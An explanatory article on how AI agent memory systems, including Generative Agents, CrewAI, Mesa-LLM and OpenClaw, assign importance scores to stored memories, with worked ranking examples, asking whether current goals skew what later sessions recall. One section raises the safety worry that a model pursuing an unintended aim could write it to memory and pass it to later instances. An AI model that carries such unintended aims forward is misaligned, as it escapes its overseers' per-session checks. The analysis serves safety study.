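# Importance scores that AI agents give their own memories, and whether they let present goals decide what is remembered

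## How agents store memories and what an importance score decides

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model reads the situation, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and chooses what to do next. It learns nothing lasting from this work, because its weights, the numbers that training produced, don't change. What it knows about the current task is held in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at one time, and that text is lost when the session ends. Developers who want an agent to work over weeks therefore often give it a memory store, a set of text records outside the model that later sessions can read. As the store fills up, the records need to be sorted. One way to do this is to give a record an importance score, a number meant to indicate how much the record matters. In some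 systems a language model assigns that number.

A model usually rates a record in the middle of a task, so that task's goals may affect the rating and so determine what the model reads a month later. Models may also rate records about goals higher than other records. There is little direct evidence on how they rate records about goals, and people infer much of what they believe about this from how the systems work.

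### Why an agent needs a store

Some agents keep no memories between runs. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype of a coding agent (an agent that reads, writes and tests software). Ark lists the tools it has run and their outputs only in main memory, so each run starts with an empty list and can reuse nothing from the run before. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) illustrates the problem with a debugging assistant that rediscovers the layout of the same codebase every Monday, then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

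Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, also begins each session with a fresh context window. In each one, it loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for developers who build their own agents, lets a model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions.

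Each record in a store is an entry, and a new run that reads the store, whether of the same model or of another, is a later instance. Suppose a coding agent works on the software of an online shop, and on Monday its user asks it to make the checkout page load faster. By evening the agent has moved half of the tax calculation into a background job. Along the way it has noticed that the invoice tests fail whenever a test run crosses midnight. It drafts two entries:

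- "Checkout speed-up: half the tax calculation moved. Finish the rest, then measure."
- "Invoice tests fail if a run crosses midnight. Rerun them."

The checkout entry is goal-related because it states an aim the agent is pursuing. The invoice entry is unrelated to Monday's work, but it could keep a later instance from wasting Thursday morning.

### From writing to deletion

Surveys divide the life of a memory entry into different stages. Du describes a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists five operations, from constructing an entry to evaluating and governing the whole store. A system can use an importance score at four points in handling the two notes above.

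**Admission** is the decision whether to store something. Du advises against keeping everything, because greetings and repeated confirmations make later searches worse, and recommends a filter along with a priority score for "task relevance and novelty". If the system stores only what scores 5 or more out of 10, and the invoice note gets a 4, Thursday's instance will have no note to find. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) describes a softer version, in which debating agents have one tier of memory for the passing details of a session and another that lasts, with a long-lived notes file for material of high importance.

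An agent that scores a memory at write time, when it creates the entry, does not yet know what the entry will be needed for. Du lists how to estimate importance "without future-sight" among the field's open problems. According to *MEMOIR* (2026), systems still largely assign importance at write time. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, objects that such scores do not change when an entry turns out to help or mislead.

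**Search rank** comes next. When an agent searches its store, the system computes a retrieval score for each entry and hands the model the few entries at the top. The Generative Agents system of 2023 adds up how recent an entry is, how relevant it is to the query, and a "poignancy" rating from 1 to 10 that a language model has given it; *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. The debating agents have a simpler formula, which shows how much a rating can do:

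retrieval score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × importance

Importance is 1.0 for a high rating, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.3 for a low one, and the system drops entries whose relevance falls below about 0.2. For example, a later instance might search on Thursday for the reason the invoice build is failing. If the invoice entry has a relevance of 0.7 and a low rating, it scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The checkout entry has a relevance of only 0.3, but Monday's high rating brings it to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.58, so it ranks above the invoice entry. The relevance figures are invented, but the system does use these weights. Under this formula, a high rating beats a low one unless the low-rated entry leads by about 0.47 in relevance, which is a lot if relevance runs from 0 to 1. Some systems rely on the score even more. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents that run on small language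 models. The framework filters entries by their stored metadata and then orders search results primarily by importance and date.

**Consolidation** is a later pass over the store that merges, rewrites or promotes entries. According to *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), it makes memories denser but risks losing details, the order of events, or conditions that a later task needs. Importance scores can trigger the pass, for instance when the scores of recent entries add up to a set total, and can also select which entries it processes. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) searches the store for "recent important events", takes up to ten results, asks a model for two or three insights and stores each insight with an importance of 0.9, regardless of its content, so the insights start with higher scores than most of the entries they came from. NOOA, an agent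 framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs its pass after a task or while the agent is idle. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) write in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* that this pass merges near-duplicates, links related entries and re-scores importance, so at least in NOOA, the score an entry gets when it is written can change later.

**Eviction** is the decision to delete an entry when space is short. *FSFM* (2026) keeps entries in a queue sorted by importance and drops the lowest first. Other designs lower the score over time. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), the importance of an entry waiting for consolidation decays exponentially at a rate of 0.001 per hour, halving about every 29 days, and entries that never reach consolidation expire. The starting score still matters under this rule, because an entry that starts with twice the importance of another falls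 to any given level about 29 days later.

An entry can also be lost without being deleted. Suppose the agent reads the top five results of each search and the invoice entry always comes sixth. The entry is still in the file, but no later instance will read it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) warns that decaying search priority too aggressively can leave stored experience "effectively inaccessible". For Thursday's instance this is the same as deletion, but it is harder to notice because there is no obvious failure. Du makes this point about agents that move records between tiers of memory, where a wrong choice produces a slightly worse answer and no error message.

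Ranking a memory low is still worth distinguishing from deleting it, because a better query can retrieve a low-ranked memory but not a deleted one. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) gives the example of an old employment record, which misleads an agent asked where a user works now but correctly answers a question about a previous job. The distinction also matters for people who want their data erased, since Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents* that a downweighted record remains retrievable under the right query, so decay does not satisfy a request for deletion.

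If a system counts every reading of an entry as a sign that it is useful, entries that start with a high rank can also keep it simply because they are read more. Furgale and colleagues built NOOA to weaken this loop. In NOOA, an entry gains strength only from searches the model chooses to make, not from the framework putting it in front of the model. The loop can still operate through those searches, because their ranking includes importance.

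### Who gives the score, and what the rater reads

The rater, meaning whatever assigns the score, may be the agent itself. In NOOA, the agent calls a tool to save an entry and labels it on a verbal scale from CRITICAL to TRIVIAL, which the framework converts to a number. The agent's context always includes a statement that the store is its own to maintain. The rater may also be a separate call to the same model, with a prompt that contains little besides the entry, or a call to a different and perhaps cheaper model. A person can also do all or part of the rating. For example, Furgale and colleagues list Cursor, a coding tool, as one where automatic memories need approval.

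Fixed code can also set the score. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* stores an exchange only if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "key insight" or "learned that", and gives every exchange stored this way the same importance. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) sets a starting score by the type of entry and changes it by a fixed rule once an action has succeeded or failed, with success scoring higher. In *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026), importance comes from an explicit annotation or, failing that, from the type of item: 1.0 for an index, 0.3 for dated ephemera and 0.6 for nearly everything else. Rules like these are crude, and they stay the same from day to day.

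When a model rates a memory, the score depends heavily on what the model is shown. If it sees only the text of the invoice entry, it has to judge the entry without knowing anything about the agent or its work. If it also sees the agent's role and goal ("you are a coding agent; your task is to speed up the checkout page"), the invoice entry starts to look irrelevant. If it sees the whole session, it may learn that the agent lost forty minutes to those tests, which is good evidence that the note matters, but it will also read many pages about checkout. More context makes the judgment better informed but also gives the present task more influence over it, and it is hard to see how to get one without the other.

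A model can also decide which memories to store without scoring them. Given the LangMem prompt in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark for the step that turns conversations into stored memories, a model reads an entire interaction and returns at most 16 memories. It gives priority to what is persistent or surprising and to what "changes how the agent should respond". It labels each memory as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other, but gives no score.

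In Du's formal description of the agent loop, the agent's active goals are an input to the function that picks its next action, but not to the function that updates the store, which takes the observation, the action, the feedback and any reward. That separation can hold fairly well when fixed code rates the entries, but it can fail when the agent rates its own, because the goals are in the same context window as the entry and nothing stops the model from using them.

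### Three separate claims

AI safety researchers worry that a model may come to pursue an aim nobody intended. If that aim is written to a memory store, it can pass to later instances and do harm beyond the session in which it arose, and a high importance score makes those instances more likely to read it. Ding and colleagues make the broader point that designers can reason about safety one episode at a time when agents have no lasting state, but that persistence turns short-lived problems into long-lived ones. The same mechanism also carries the half-finished checkout work over to Tuesday, as the user wants.

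The worry rests on three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

To test whether the rater's present concerns shape the score, one would hold an entry fixed, change the task the rater is working on, and see whether the score changes. A keyword rule would give the same score each time. The score from a model that reads only the entry's text should change little, though the agent wrote that text during an earlier task and its wording may reflect some of that task's concerns.

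How much an importance score affects what later instances read depends on how the system uses it. If the store is a short file loaded whole into every session, even a badly skewed score changes nothing. The score matters when there is a cutoff, such as an admission threshold, a top-five retrieval limit or a storage limit, and its effect then depends on its weight relative to relevance. A score from fixed code can have as large an effect as one from a model.

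*Goal-related entries get higher scores than equally useful others.* This is hard to establish because it requires a measure of usefulness that does not come from the rater. The checkout entry deserves a high score if the next session is going to finish the checkout work. There is a bias only if another entry that is just as useful to later instances gets a lower score. This claim also doesn't follow from the others. A rater influenced by the current task might score file names and error messages from that task above statements of aims, while a rater given only the entry's text might give high scores to anything that sounds like a plan or a deadline.

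Systems can also favour goals through explicit rules, separately from the model's importance ratings. NOOA's pruning never removes an open to-do item, however far its score has decayed. *Memory That Looks Forward* includes a term in its formula for items linked to unfinished business, with a weight of 0.15 against 0.30 for importance. Developers can read and change these rules. If a model's ratings favour goals in the same way, that preference isn't written in the code, and finding it requires comparing many ratings.

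## Generative Agents: the 1 to 10 poignancy rating

Most of these systems score memories with a scheme copied from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes Smallville, a simulated town in the style of The Sims where 25 characters get up, go to work, gossip and make plans. The language model gpt-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, produced everything the characters did and said. It was the second choice even in 2023, because OpenAI was still offering GPT-4 to developers by invitation only. The simulation covered two days of game time, took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars.

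Park and colleagues wanted to create characters whose behaviour people would find believable, rather than agents that finish a job, and this explains some of what follows.

The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character, which the system splits into separate initial memories. John Lin's paragraph covers his pharmacy, his wife and son, and his opinion of the neighbours. The system then adds an entry for whatever the character does or perceives, down to "The refrigerator is empty". Park and colleagues call this store the memory stream. Each entry has a description in ordinary language, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. The stream also holds the character's plans and the general conclusions that the system draws from older entries.

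Generative Agents doesn't filter what enters the memory stream and deletes nothing from it, so a low score can only keep a memory from coming up in a search. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* calls the stream an append-only log. Each time a character has to act, the system calls a new instance of the model, which reads only what the search returns.

### What the rater sees

When the system creates a memory, it prompts the model to rate it from 1, "purely mundane", to 10, "extremely poignant". The prompt gives brushing teeth and making the bed as examples of the low end, and a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of the high end. It then presents the text of one memory, and the model fills in a whole number. Park and colleagues report a 2 for "cleaning up the room" and an 8 for "asking your crush out on a date". The system saves the rating when it stores the memory, and *MEMOIR* notes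 that the rating stays fixed afterwards.

Poignancy is an odd measure of what will be useful later. The online shop's two notes, about the half-finished checkout work and the invoice tests that fail at midnight, are nothing like a break-up or a college acceptance, so a model that applied the anchors literally would rate both near the bottom. In Smallville, running for mayor or throwing a Valentine's Day party carries some emotional weight, but the student Klaus Mueller's plan to spend 180 minutes reading and taking notes for a research paper is closer to making the bed. The anchors therefore seem to raise the rating of a goal-related entry only if the goal is dramatic. This is an inference from the wording of the prompt, and the two published ratings are too few to test it.

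Park and colleagues describe importance as a score for memories that "the agent believes to be important", but the prompt they print contains no information about the agent beyond what is in the memory's own text. It doesn't separately state who the agent is, what job it has or what it is trying to do that week, so the character's present concerns can affect the rating only if they appear in the memory.

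Generative Agents includes a character's goals in several prompts, but the prompt that rates memories has no place for them. The prompts for conversations and for deciding whether a character should react to something open with a paragraph about the character's overall goals and disposition. The planning prompt for Eddy Lin, a music student, mentions that he wants to spend more hours a day on his new composition. In the design as published, then, a character's present concerns can affect the score only through the wording of the memory being rated.

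Present goals could still affect the rating through the wording of the memory. The model writes the description of a character's action with the character's plan as context, so it could describe the same afternoon of work as "Isabella is putting up decorations" or "Isabella is putting up decorations for her Valentine's Day party". A model given only the text would probably rate the second description higher because it mentions a goal.

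Park and colleagues also released the simulation's code, which may differ from the paper in two ways that matter here. First, the rating prompt in the code may also contain the character's self-description, including what the character is currently busy with. If it does, present concerns affect every rating directly, and the same event could get a 7 for Eddy in the week of his deadline and a 3 the week after. Second, the code may give plans a fixed score. If it does, a plan's rank in a search partly reflects a number that a programmer chose, which is no evidence of how important the model would rate the plan. The paper gives one rating prompt and mentions no special score for plans, but this doesn't settle what the code does. The conclusion that the rater doesn't know the character's goals therefore holds for the published prompt, and anyone who reuses the code would need to check whether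 it holds there too.

### One search, step by step

When a character needs its memories, the system scores every entry in the stream against a query and puts as many of the highest-ranking entries as will fit into the prompt. The score has three parts.

- **Recency** is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the entry. It falls to about 0.89 after a day and to one half after a little under six days.
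- **Importance** is the poignancy rating.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the entry and the query. The system uses the model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

These quantities have different ranges, so the system rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1. It subtracts the lowest value in the stream and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest. Then it adds them up:

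retrieval score = recency + importance + relevance

Each part could have its own weight, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports the same weights for the released implementation.

In this example, the system searches the memory stream of Maria Lopez, a student with a crush on Klaus, for what she needs to buy. The stream has only four entries to keep the arithmetic short. The ratings for cleaning the room and for the date come from the paper, and the other raw figures are invented.

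| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Rating | Similarity to query | Recency, rescaled | Importance, rescaled | Relevance, rescaled | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking her crush out on a date | 24 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| Cleaning up the room | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Studying for a chemistry test | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
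| The refrigerator is empty | 48 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the refrigerator entry answers the question, and it ranks last. If the prompt had room for two memories, it would include the date and the clean room but not the entry needed to answer the question. Without the importance column, the order would be the room (1.50), the refrigerator (1.00), the chemistry test (0.79) and the date (0.73). Adding the rating moves the date from last place to first and the refrigerator from second place to last.

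The rescaling exaggerates small differences when a stream has few entries, as with the four here. In a larger stream whose ratings run from 1 to 10, an 8 adds (8 − 2) / 9 = 0.67 more to the score than a 2. The entry rated 2 has to make up that difference through recency and relevance, which together can contribute at most 2.

For two equally recent entries, this means the lower-rated one needs a lead in relevance of two thirds of the whole range to make up for its rating. If the similarities in the stream run from 0.2 to 0.8, its similarity to the query must be 0.4 higher than the other entry's.

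When two entries are equally relevant, the number of hours since retrieval that a higher importance rating can offset depends on how old the memory stream is. In a two-day simulation whose oldest entry has gone 48 hours without retrieval, an entry rated 8 and last retrieved 31 hours ago ties with an entry rated 2 and retrieved just now. In a stream that has run for many months, the oldest recency values are close to zero, and the same gap in ratings offsets about nine days. Because the formula rescales recency, a rating gap offsets more hours as the agent gets older, which a developer who tests a system for two days wouldn't notice.

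The weights also matter a good deal. If a developer sets them to 0.5 for recency, 3.0 for relevance and 2.0 for importance, Maria's refrigerator entry scores 3.00 and the date 2.99, so the useful memory narrowly ranks first. In a stream with the full range of ratings, an 8 then adds 1.33 points more than a 2. A difference in age can't make up for that, because recency contributes at most 0.5, but a lead of about 0.44 in rescaled relevance can.

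Recency also creates the kind of loop that NOOA's developers tried to weaken. It is measured from a memory's last retrieval, not from the event, so a search makes the entries it returns look new again. Suppose Maria's prompt takes the top two memories and the system runs the same search an hour later. The date now has a rescaled recency of 1.00 instead of 0.48, while the refrigerator remains the oldest entry. The date's lead over the refrigerator grows from 0.73 to 1.25 only because the first search retrieved it.

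The system builds the retrieval query from the character's current situation, so the present does affect which memories are retrieved. A search is supposed to work this way, because it should serve the character's concerns when it needs the memory. The importance rating was made earlier, and the formula gives it the same weight as relevance to the query.

### When the system reflects

The ratings also determine when characters reflect, a step that consolidates their memories. Park and colleagues added reflection because they found that characters with only raw observations drew poor conclusions. For example, when a user asked Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he passed most often but had never really talked to. The system adds up the ratings of the latest events and starts a reflection when the total exceeds 150, which happened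 two or three times per game day.

In Generative Agents, a character reflects when the importance scores of its recent events add up to more than 150. That takes 19 events rated 8, or 76 events rated 2, so a character having an eventful afternoon can reflect after far fewer observations than one having a quiet afternoon.

The step then runs as follows:

1. The system gives the model the 100 most recent records in the stream, whatever their ratings, and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer.
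2. It uses each question as a query in an ordinary search, which may bring up older entries and earlier reflections.
3. It gives the model the results and asks for insights, with the numbers of the records that support each one.
4. It stores the insights in the stream as new entries with pointers to their evidence. One of Klaus's is that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification.

The rating determines when the first of these steps happens, but not which records the model reads in it. The batch includes a memory from this morning rated 2 but not one from last week rated 9. The search for evidence uses the usual formula, which includes the rating.

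If a character's events have an average score of 1.5 or less, more than 100 of them pass before the total exceeds 150. The model bases its questions on only the latest 100, so the earliest events don't affect what the reflection is about, though they can still be retrieved as evidence.

Some rating errors that don't affect search do affect reflection. Suppose a model adds 2 to every rating. In a search, the rescaling cancels this out because the lowest and highest ratings rise together, so the ranking stays the same. But the total that triggers reflection stays at 150. Events that would have been rated 2 are now rated 4, so the agent reflects after 38 of them instead of 76. Changing the underlying model can therefore change how often an agent reflects, even if the new model ranks memories in the same order.

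For goal-related entries, reflection may matter more than the rating does. It turns a run of dull observations, such as Klaus reading a book or talking to a librarian, into a statement about what Klaus is devoted to, even if none of those observations has a high rating. Reflection tends to produce statements about what a character cares about because the model is prompted for high-level insights about a person. Once such a statement is in the stream, every later search ranks it alongside ordinary observations.

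### What the evaluation tested

Park and colleagues tested their design by interviewing the characters at the end of the two game days, with five questions each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. They then had 100 people each watch a replay of one character's life and rank five sets of answers to the 25 questions from most to least believable. Four sets came from versions of the system, and crowdworkers wrote the fifth in the character's voice. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in competitive games, in which a higher score means more wins.

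| Version | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memories at all.

These ablations, which are tests that remove part of a system to see what it contributes, each removed a type of memory, and none removed part of the retrieval score. The experiment is good evidence that characters give more believable answers when they have access to their observations, plans and reflections. It is not evidence about the importance term, because no version had recency and relevance without it. Park and colleagues write that asking the model for a number "is effective", but no comparison in the evaluation supports this. They suggest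 fine-tuning the recency, relevance and importance functions as future work.

The researchers could have run the missing test by setting the weight of importance to 0, or shuffling the ratings among the entries, and then asking the same characters the same questions. This would have taken few resources compared with the simulation itself. It would also have fitted the study's design, since all the versions already shared one history. The researchers ran the full system for two days and cut off access to parts of the memory only for the interviews.

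Some failures in the simulation look as if the score might have caused them. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Another character, Tom, wasn't sure there would be a Valentine's Day party, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The search had returned the entry about his plan but missed the entry about the party itself.

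Tom's case shows that the system can retrieve an intention without the facts it depends on, which muddled his answer. Park and colleagues don't give the scores of the two entries, so the case doesn't establish that the aim was rated more important than the fact. The entry about the planned discussion may instead have been closer to the query or retrieved more recently.

The party also shows that an aim can spread without a high rating to explain it. The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold the party at the start. It entered her stream as an ordinary memory and spread through conversations, and by the end of the second day 13 of the 25 characters, including her, knew about the party. Five of the 12 she had invited came. When the researchers asked the other seven why they hadn't, three named a conflict, including Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show.

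### What the copies changed

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, nearly all later work on agent memory either refines one component of the formula or replaces it with something more sophisticated. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a memory module whose rating prompt repeats the poignancy wording almost word for word. CrewAI and OpenClaw, two agent frameworks, also attach importance scores to memories. Park taught the scheme in a Stanford course in autumn 2024. *Architecting Generative Agents* (Park, 2024) presented the score as a weighted sum without fixed weights, and students built the retrieval function as their first assignment.

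Most adaptations change how the score is calculated. *AURA* (2026), which describes agents that probe for what a user needs but hasn't asked for, gives importance the largest weight, 0.4, compared with 0.3 each for recency and relevance. It also divides the rating by 10 instead of rescaling it against the other memories in the store. A rating of 8 therefore adds 0.24 more to a memory's score than a rating of 2, however old the store is, and a memory rated 2 needs 0.8 more relevance to make up the difference. When no language model is available, the system still rates memories for emotional salience, using keywords.

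A course exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has students compare the standard formula with a version that adds a fourth term for how emotional a memory is, multiplied by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. A very bad memory can gain up to 1.5 points from this term, more than importance or relevance can add. The poignancy rating is already higher for emotional memories, so the new version partly counts emotion twice.

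The change most relevant to present goals is in Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for simulated agents. Its developers credit the Generative Agents paper and code and use the same rescaling and decay of 0.995, but they replaced the poignancy scale with a 1 to 5 rating of how much an entry helps with "a specific problem or task". The rating request contains the new event and up to five of the latest entries but does not state the task, so the model has to work it out from what the agent has just been doing.

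Suppose the coding agent at the online shop used Mesa-LLM's module. When it noted that the invoice tests fail at midnight, its last five entries would all be about the checkout page. By the standard in the prompt, a rating of 1 or 2 would be reasonable, since the note contributes almost nothing to the checkout work. The module's search function doesn't take a query. It ranks entries by importance plus recency and leaves out relevance, which the developers describe as pending. By default it returns the 30 highest-scoring entries from a store of at most 200, which drops its oldest entry when full. On Thursday, with the invoice build failing, no choice of search terms would bring the note back. In Smallville, a close match to the query could make up for a low rating. Mesa-LLM has removed that remedy while making the rating depend on the work in progress.

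## CrewAI and OpenClaw: importance scores in two agent frameworks

CrewAI and OpenClaw both build on the 2023 formula from Smallville, and unlike Mesa-LLM they still compare entries with a query. CrewAI is a Python framework for building teams of agents, called crews. Each agent has a role, a goal and a backstory, and works through tasks that a developer describes. OpenClaw runs a personal agent that its owner talks to through chat channels and that can do scheduled work while the owner is away. In CrewAI, a model's importance rating counts in every search. OpenClaw also uses an importance score in search, but ignores it when fixed code chooses which of the agent's notes become candidates for the file the agent reads in every session.

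### What CrewAI infers when it saves an entry

CrewAI replaced several separate memory types with a single `Memory` class. When a developer passes it a piece of text, a model reads the text and fills in whatever the developer hasn't specified. CrewAI's *Memory*, the documentation page as of 12 May 2026, lists four things:

- **Scope** is the entry's place in a tree of paths, such as `/project/alpha`. The model reads the existing tree and can add a branch to it.
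- **Categories** are labels for what the entry is about.
- **Importance** is a number from 0 to 1.
- **Metadata** covers the people, dates and topics that the text mentions.

Developers can set the scope, categories and importance themselves, in which case they or their code do the rating. The design was still in place on 7 July, when CrewAI's *Memory* opened with the same overview.

CrewAI's *How we built Cognitive Memory for Agentic Systems* explains the importance field with a one-line comment, "How much this matters (0-1)". The model that rated memories in Smallville was given toothbrushing and break-ups as examples of the two ends of its scale. A model given only CrewAI's comment would have to decide for itself whether to rate an entry by how much it matters to the current task, to the project, or to someone reading the store next year. The prompt in CrewAI's code may give more guidance.

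Developers rarely need to call the save function themselves. If they switch memory on for a crew, a model breaks the output of each finished task into facts, and the system saves each fact as its own entry. In the company's example, a paragraph about infrastructure becomes four facts: the team recommends the PostgreSQL database, it will cost about $2,400 a month, user data must stay in the EU, and the operations staff prefer managed services. The recommendation gets a high importance score. Splitting the output lets a search return one fact instead of the whole paragraph, and if the team later changes databases, the recommendation can be replaced without changing the cost estimate.

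### Whether the rater knows the agent's role and goal

CrewAI's memory system uses a model in two steps, each with different input. *CrewAI Memory*, a code review by the developers of the note-keeping system Commonplace, traces both steps at one fixed commit. The reviewers last checked it on 16 May 2026.

The extraction step receives the task description, the agent's role, the expected output and the final output, but not the agent's goal. Later, when the system saves each extracted statement, a model infers its scope, categories and importance. According to the documentation, the model analyses the statement's content and the scope tree. The tree may contain names such as `/agent/researcher`, which hint faintly at who is working on what.

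By this account, the model that chooses what to store is given the agent's role and task, while the model that assigns the importance score is given little beyond the sentence it is scoring. This scoring step is close to the published Smallville prompt. The account rests on one reading of one version, so developers who depend on it should check the analysis prompt in the version they run.

The missing goal makes less difference than one might expect. CrewAI's sample researcher has the goal "Find and analyze information", which would hardly affect how anyone judged an entry. The task description, which the extraction step receives, is much closer to a present concern.

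For the shop's coding agent, extraction could matter more than the rating. The bundle contains the agent's final answer but not the record of the commands it ran. If Monday's task was to make the checkout page load faster, the final answer will probably report on the tax calculation. The agent also noticed the failing invoice tests, but unless it mentions them in that answer, there will be no note about them to extract or rate. An expected output such as "a summary of the changes to the checkout page" makes the omission more likely.

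The agent can prevent this by saving the note itself with a tool that crews provide. But then it has to decide, in the middle of the checkout work, that something unrelated to checkout is worth keeping. Either way, before any importance score exists, the present task has already affected what gets into memory. The review describes code paths and doesn't measure how much is lost this way.

### How far importance moves a search result

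Before each task, the agent searches the store using the task description as its query. CrewAI's model first distils a query of 200 characters or more into narrower ones. The system then ranks the entries by a composite score:

composite score = semantic weight × similarity + recency weight × decay + importance weight × importance

Similarity is 1 / (1 + distance), where distance is how far the entry's embedding is from the query's. Decay is 0.5^(age / half-life), so it is 1 for a new entry and 0.5 when the entry's age reaches the half-life. Importance is the number saved with the entry. Unlike Generative Agents, CrewAI doesn't rescale these three values against the rest of the store, so an entry's score for a given query doesn't depend on what else is stored.

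Developers choose the weights, and the documentation suggests some settings. For a knowledge base about software architecture, it suggests 0.1 for recency, 0.5 for semantic similarity and 0.4 for importance, with a half-life of 180 days. For reviewing a sprint, a short block of development work, it suggests 0.5 for recency, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for importance, with a half-life of 7 days. A third example, for a crew with no stated purpose, uses 0.4 for recency, 0.4 for similarity and 0.2 for importance, with a half-life of 14 days.

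Under the architecture weights, recency adds at most 0.1 to an entry's score. A lead of 0.25 in importance adds the same amount (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1), as does a lead of 0.2 in similarity. If two entries match the query equally well, a ten-year-old entry rated 0.75 for importance therefore ranks level with one rated 0.5 that the agent has just written.

Suppose the shop's agent searches on Thursday for why the invoice build is failing, and its memory holds both of Monday's notes and a six-month-old decision to keep all prices in cents. The similarities and ratings below are invented, but the weights are CrewAI's.

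| Entry | Similarity | Age in days | Importance | Architecture weights | Sprint weights | Third example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store all prices in cents | 0.60 | 180 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Checkout speed-up is half done | 0.55 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Invoice tests fail if a run crosses midnight | 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The invoice note matches the query best, but it doesn't come first under any of the three settings. It and the checkout note are both from Monday, so recency doesn't affect their order, and the checkout note's lead of 0.5 in importance outweighs the invoice note's lead of 0.2 in similarity each time. The margin is narrow under the third setting, where an importance rating of 0.5 for the invoice note would reverse the order. The same rating would produce a tie under the sprint weights.

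The company's blog post says that a critical architecture decision from six months ago will outrank a trivial note from yesterday that mentions "database". That depends on the settings and on whether the rater recognised which entry was critical and which was trivial. The decision about prices ranks first under the architecture weights but a distant last under the other two, because a half-life of 7 or 14 days leaves it with almost no recency score.

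The similarity formula also increases the influence of importance. If the index uses cosine distance, which is 0 for texts whose embeddings point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones, an unrelated entry still has a similarity of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, while a fairly close match at distance 0.4 has about 0.71. Under the architecture weights, that gap of 0.21 adds only about 0.11 to the better match's score, which an importance lead of 0.27 cancels.

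Importance doesn't decay, so a note about an aim can still rank high after the aim is met. Suppose the agent finished the checkout work long ago and the half-done note is now a year old. It scores 0.28 for similarity, 0.02 for recency and 0.32 for importance, a total of 0.62. Then the invoice tests fail again, and the agent writes a new note about it that day with the same importance rating of 0.3 as before. The new note scores 0.375 + 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.595, so it ranks below the year-old note about finished work.

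Agents can also read the same memory store with different weights. CrewAI suggests that a planning agent give more weight to importance and an executing agent more to recency. With those weights, a skewed importance rating would affect the planner most, and the planner chooses what the other agents work on.

### When a new entry resembles an old one

CrewAI has one mechanism that could remove or revise the old checkout note. When the system saves an entry, it looks for similar ones. If the similarity exceeds 0.85, a model decides whether to keep the old record, update it with merged text that the model writes, or delete it as outdated or contradicted. The model also decides whether to insert the new text as a separate record.

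In the company's example, the store holds "We use PostgreSQL for the user database" and the developer saves "We migrated to MySQL last week". The system detects the contradiction, updates the old record and keeps the context of the migration. This only works if the two sentences are similar enough to cross the threshold, and they share very few words. Similarly, for the checkout note, an entry reading "Checkout speed-up finished and measured" may be close enough to trigger the comparison, while "Tax now runs in the background, page loads in 0.9 seconds" may not. In that case, both notes stay in the store with their original ratings.

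An agent's later experience doesn't correct a rating either, because the composite formula has no term for whether an entry helped. The reviewers at Commonplace also point out that a record keeps no link to the raw task output it came from or the prompt that produced it, so a developer has little information to explain a puzzling 0.9. They list evaluation-backed weights as something to watch for in later versions. The blog post claims that a crew's thousand-and-first run will be faster and cheaper than its first, but gives no measurements.

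### OpenClaw's score for search

OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files with an index beside them. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, as of 29 July 2026, the agent writes its observations into a dated file each day while it works. Lasting facts go in `MEMORY.md`, and the owner's preferences and active projects go in `USER.md`. OpenClaw loads both of these files into every session within a size limit. It never loads the daily notes automatically, so the agent has to search for them.

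The search multiplies where CrewAI adds:

retrieval score = relevance × recency decay × importance multiplier

*OpenClaw Memory System Research*, a reading of the code as of 6 May 2026, gives the default relevance score as 0.7 times the embedding similarity plus 0.3 times a keyword score. Recency has a half-life of 30 days, so a daily note from 90 days ago keeps 12.5% of its score. The same reading lists `MEMORY.md` as exempt from decay.

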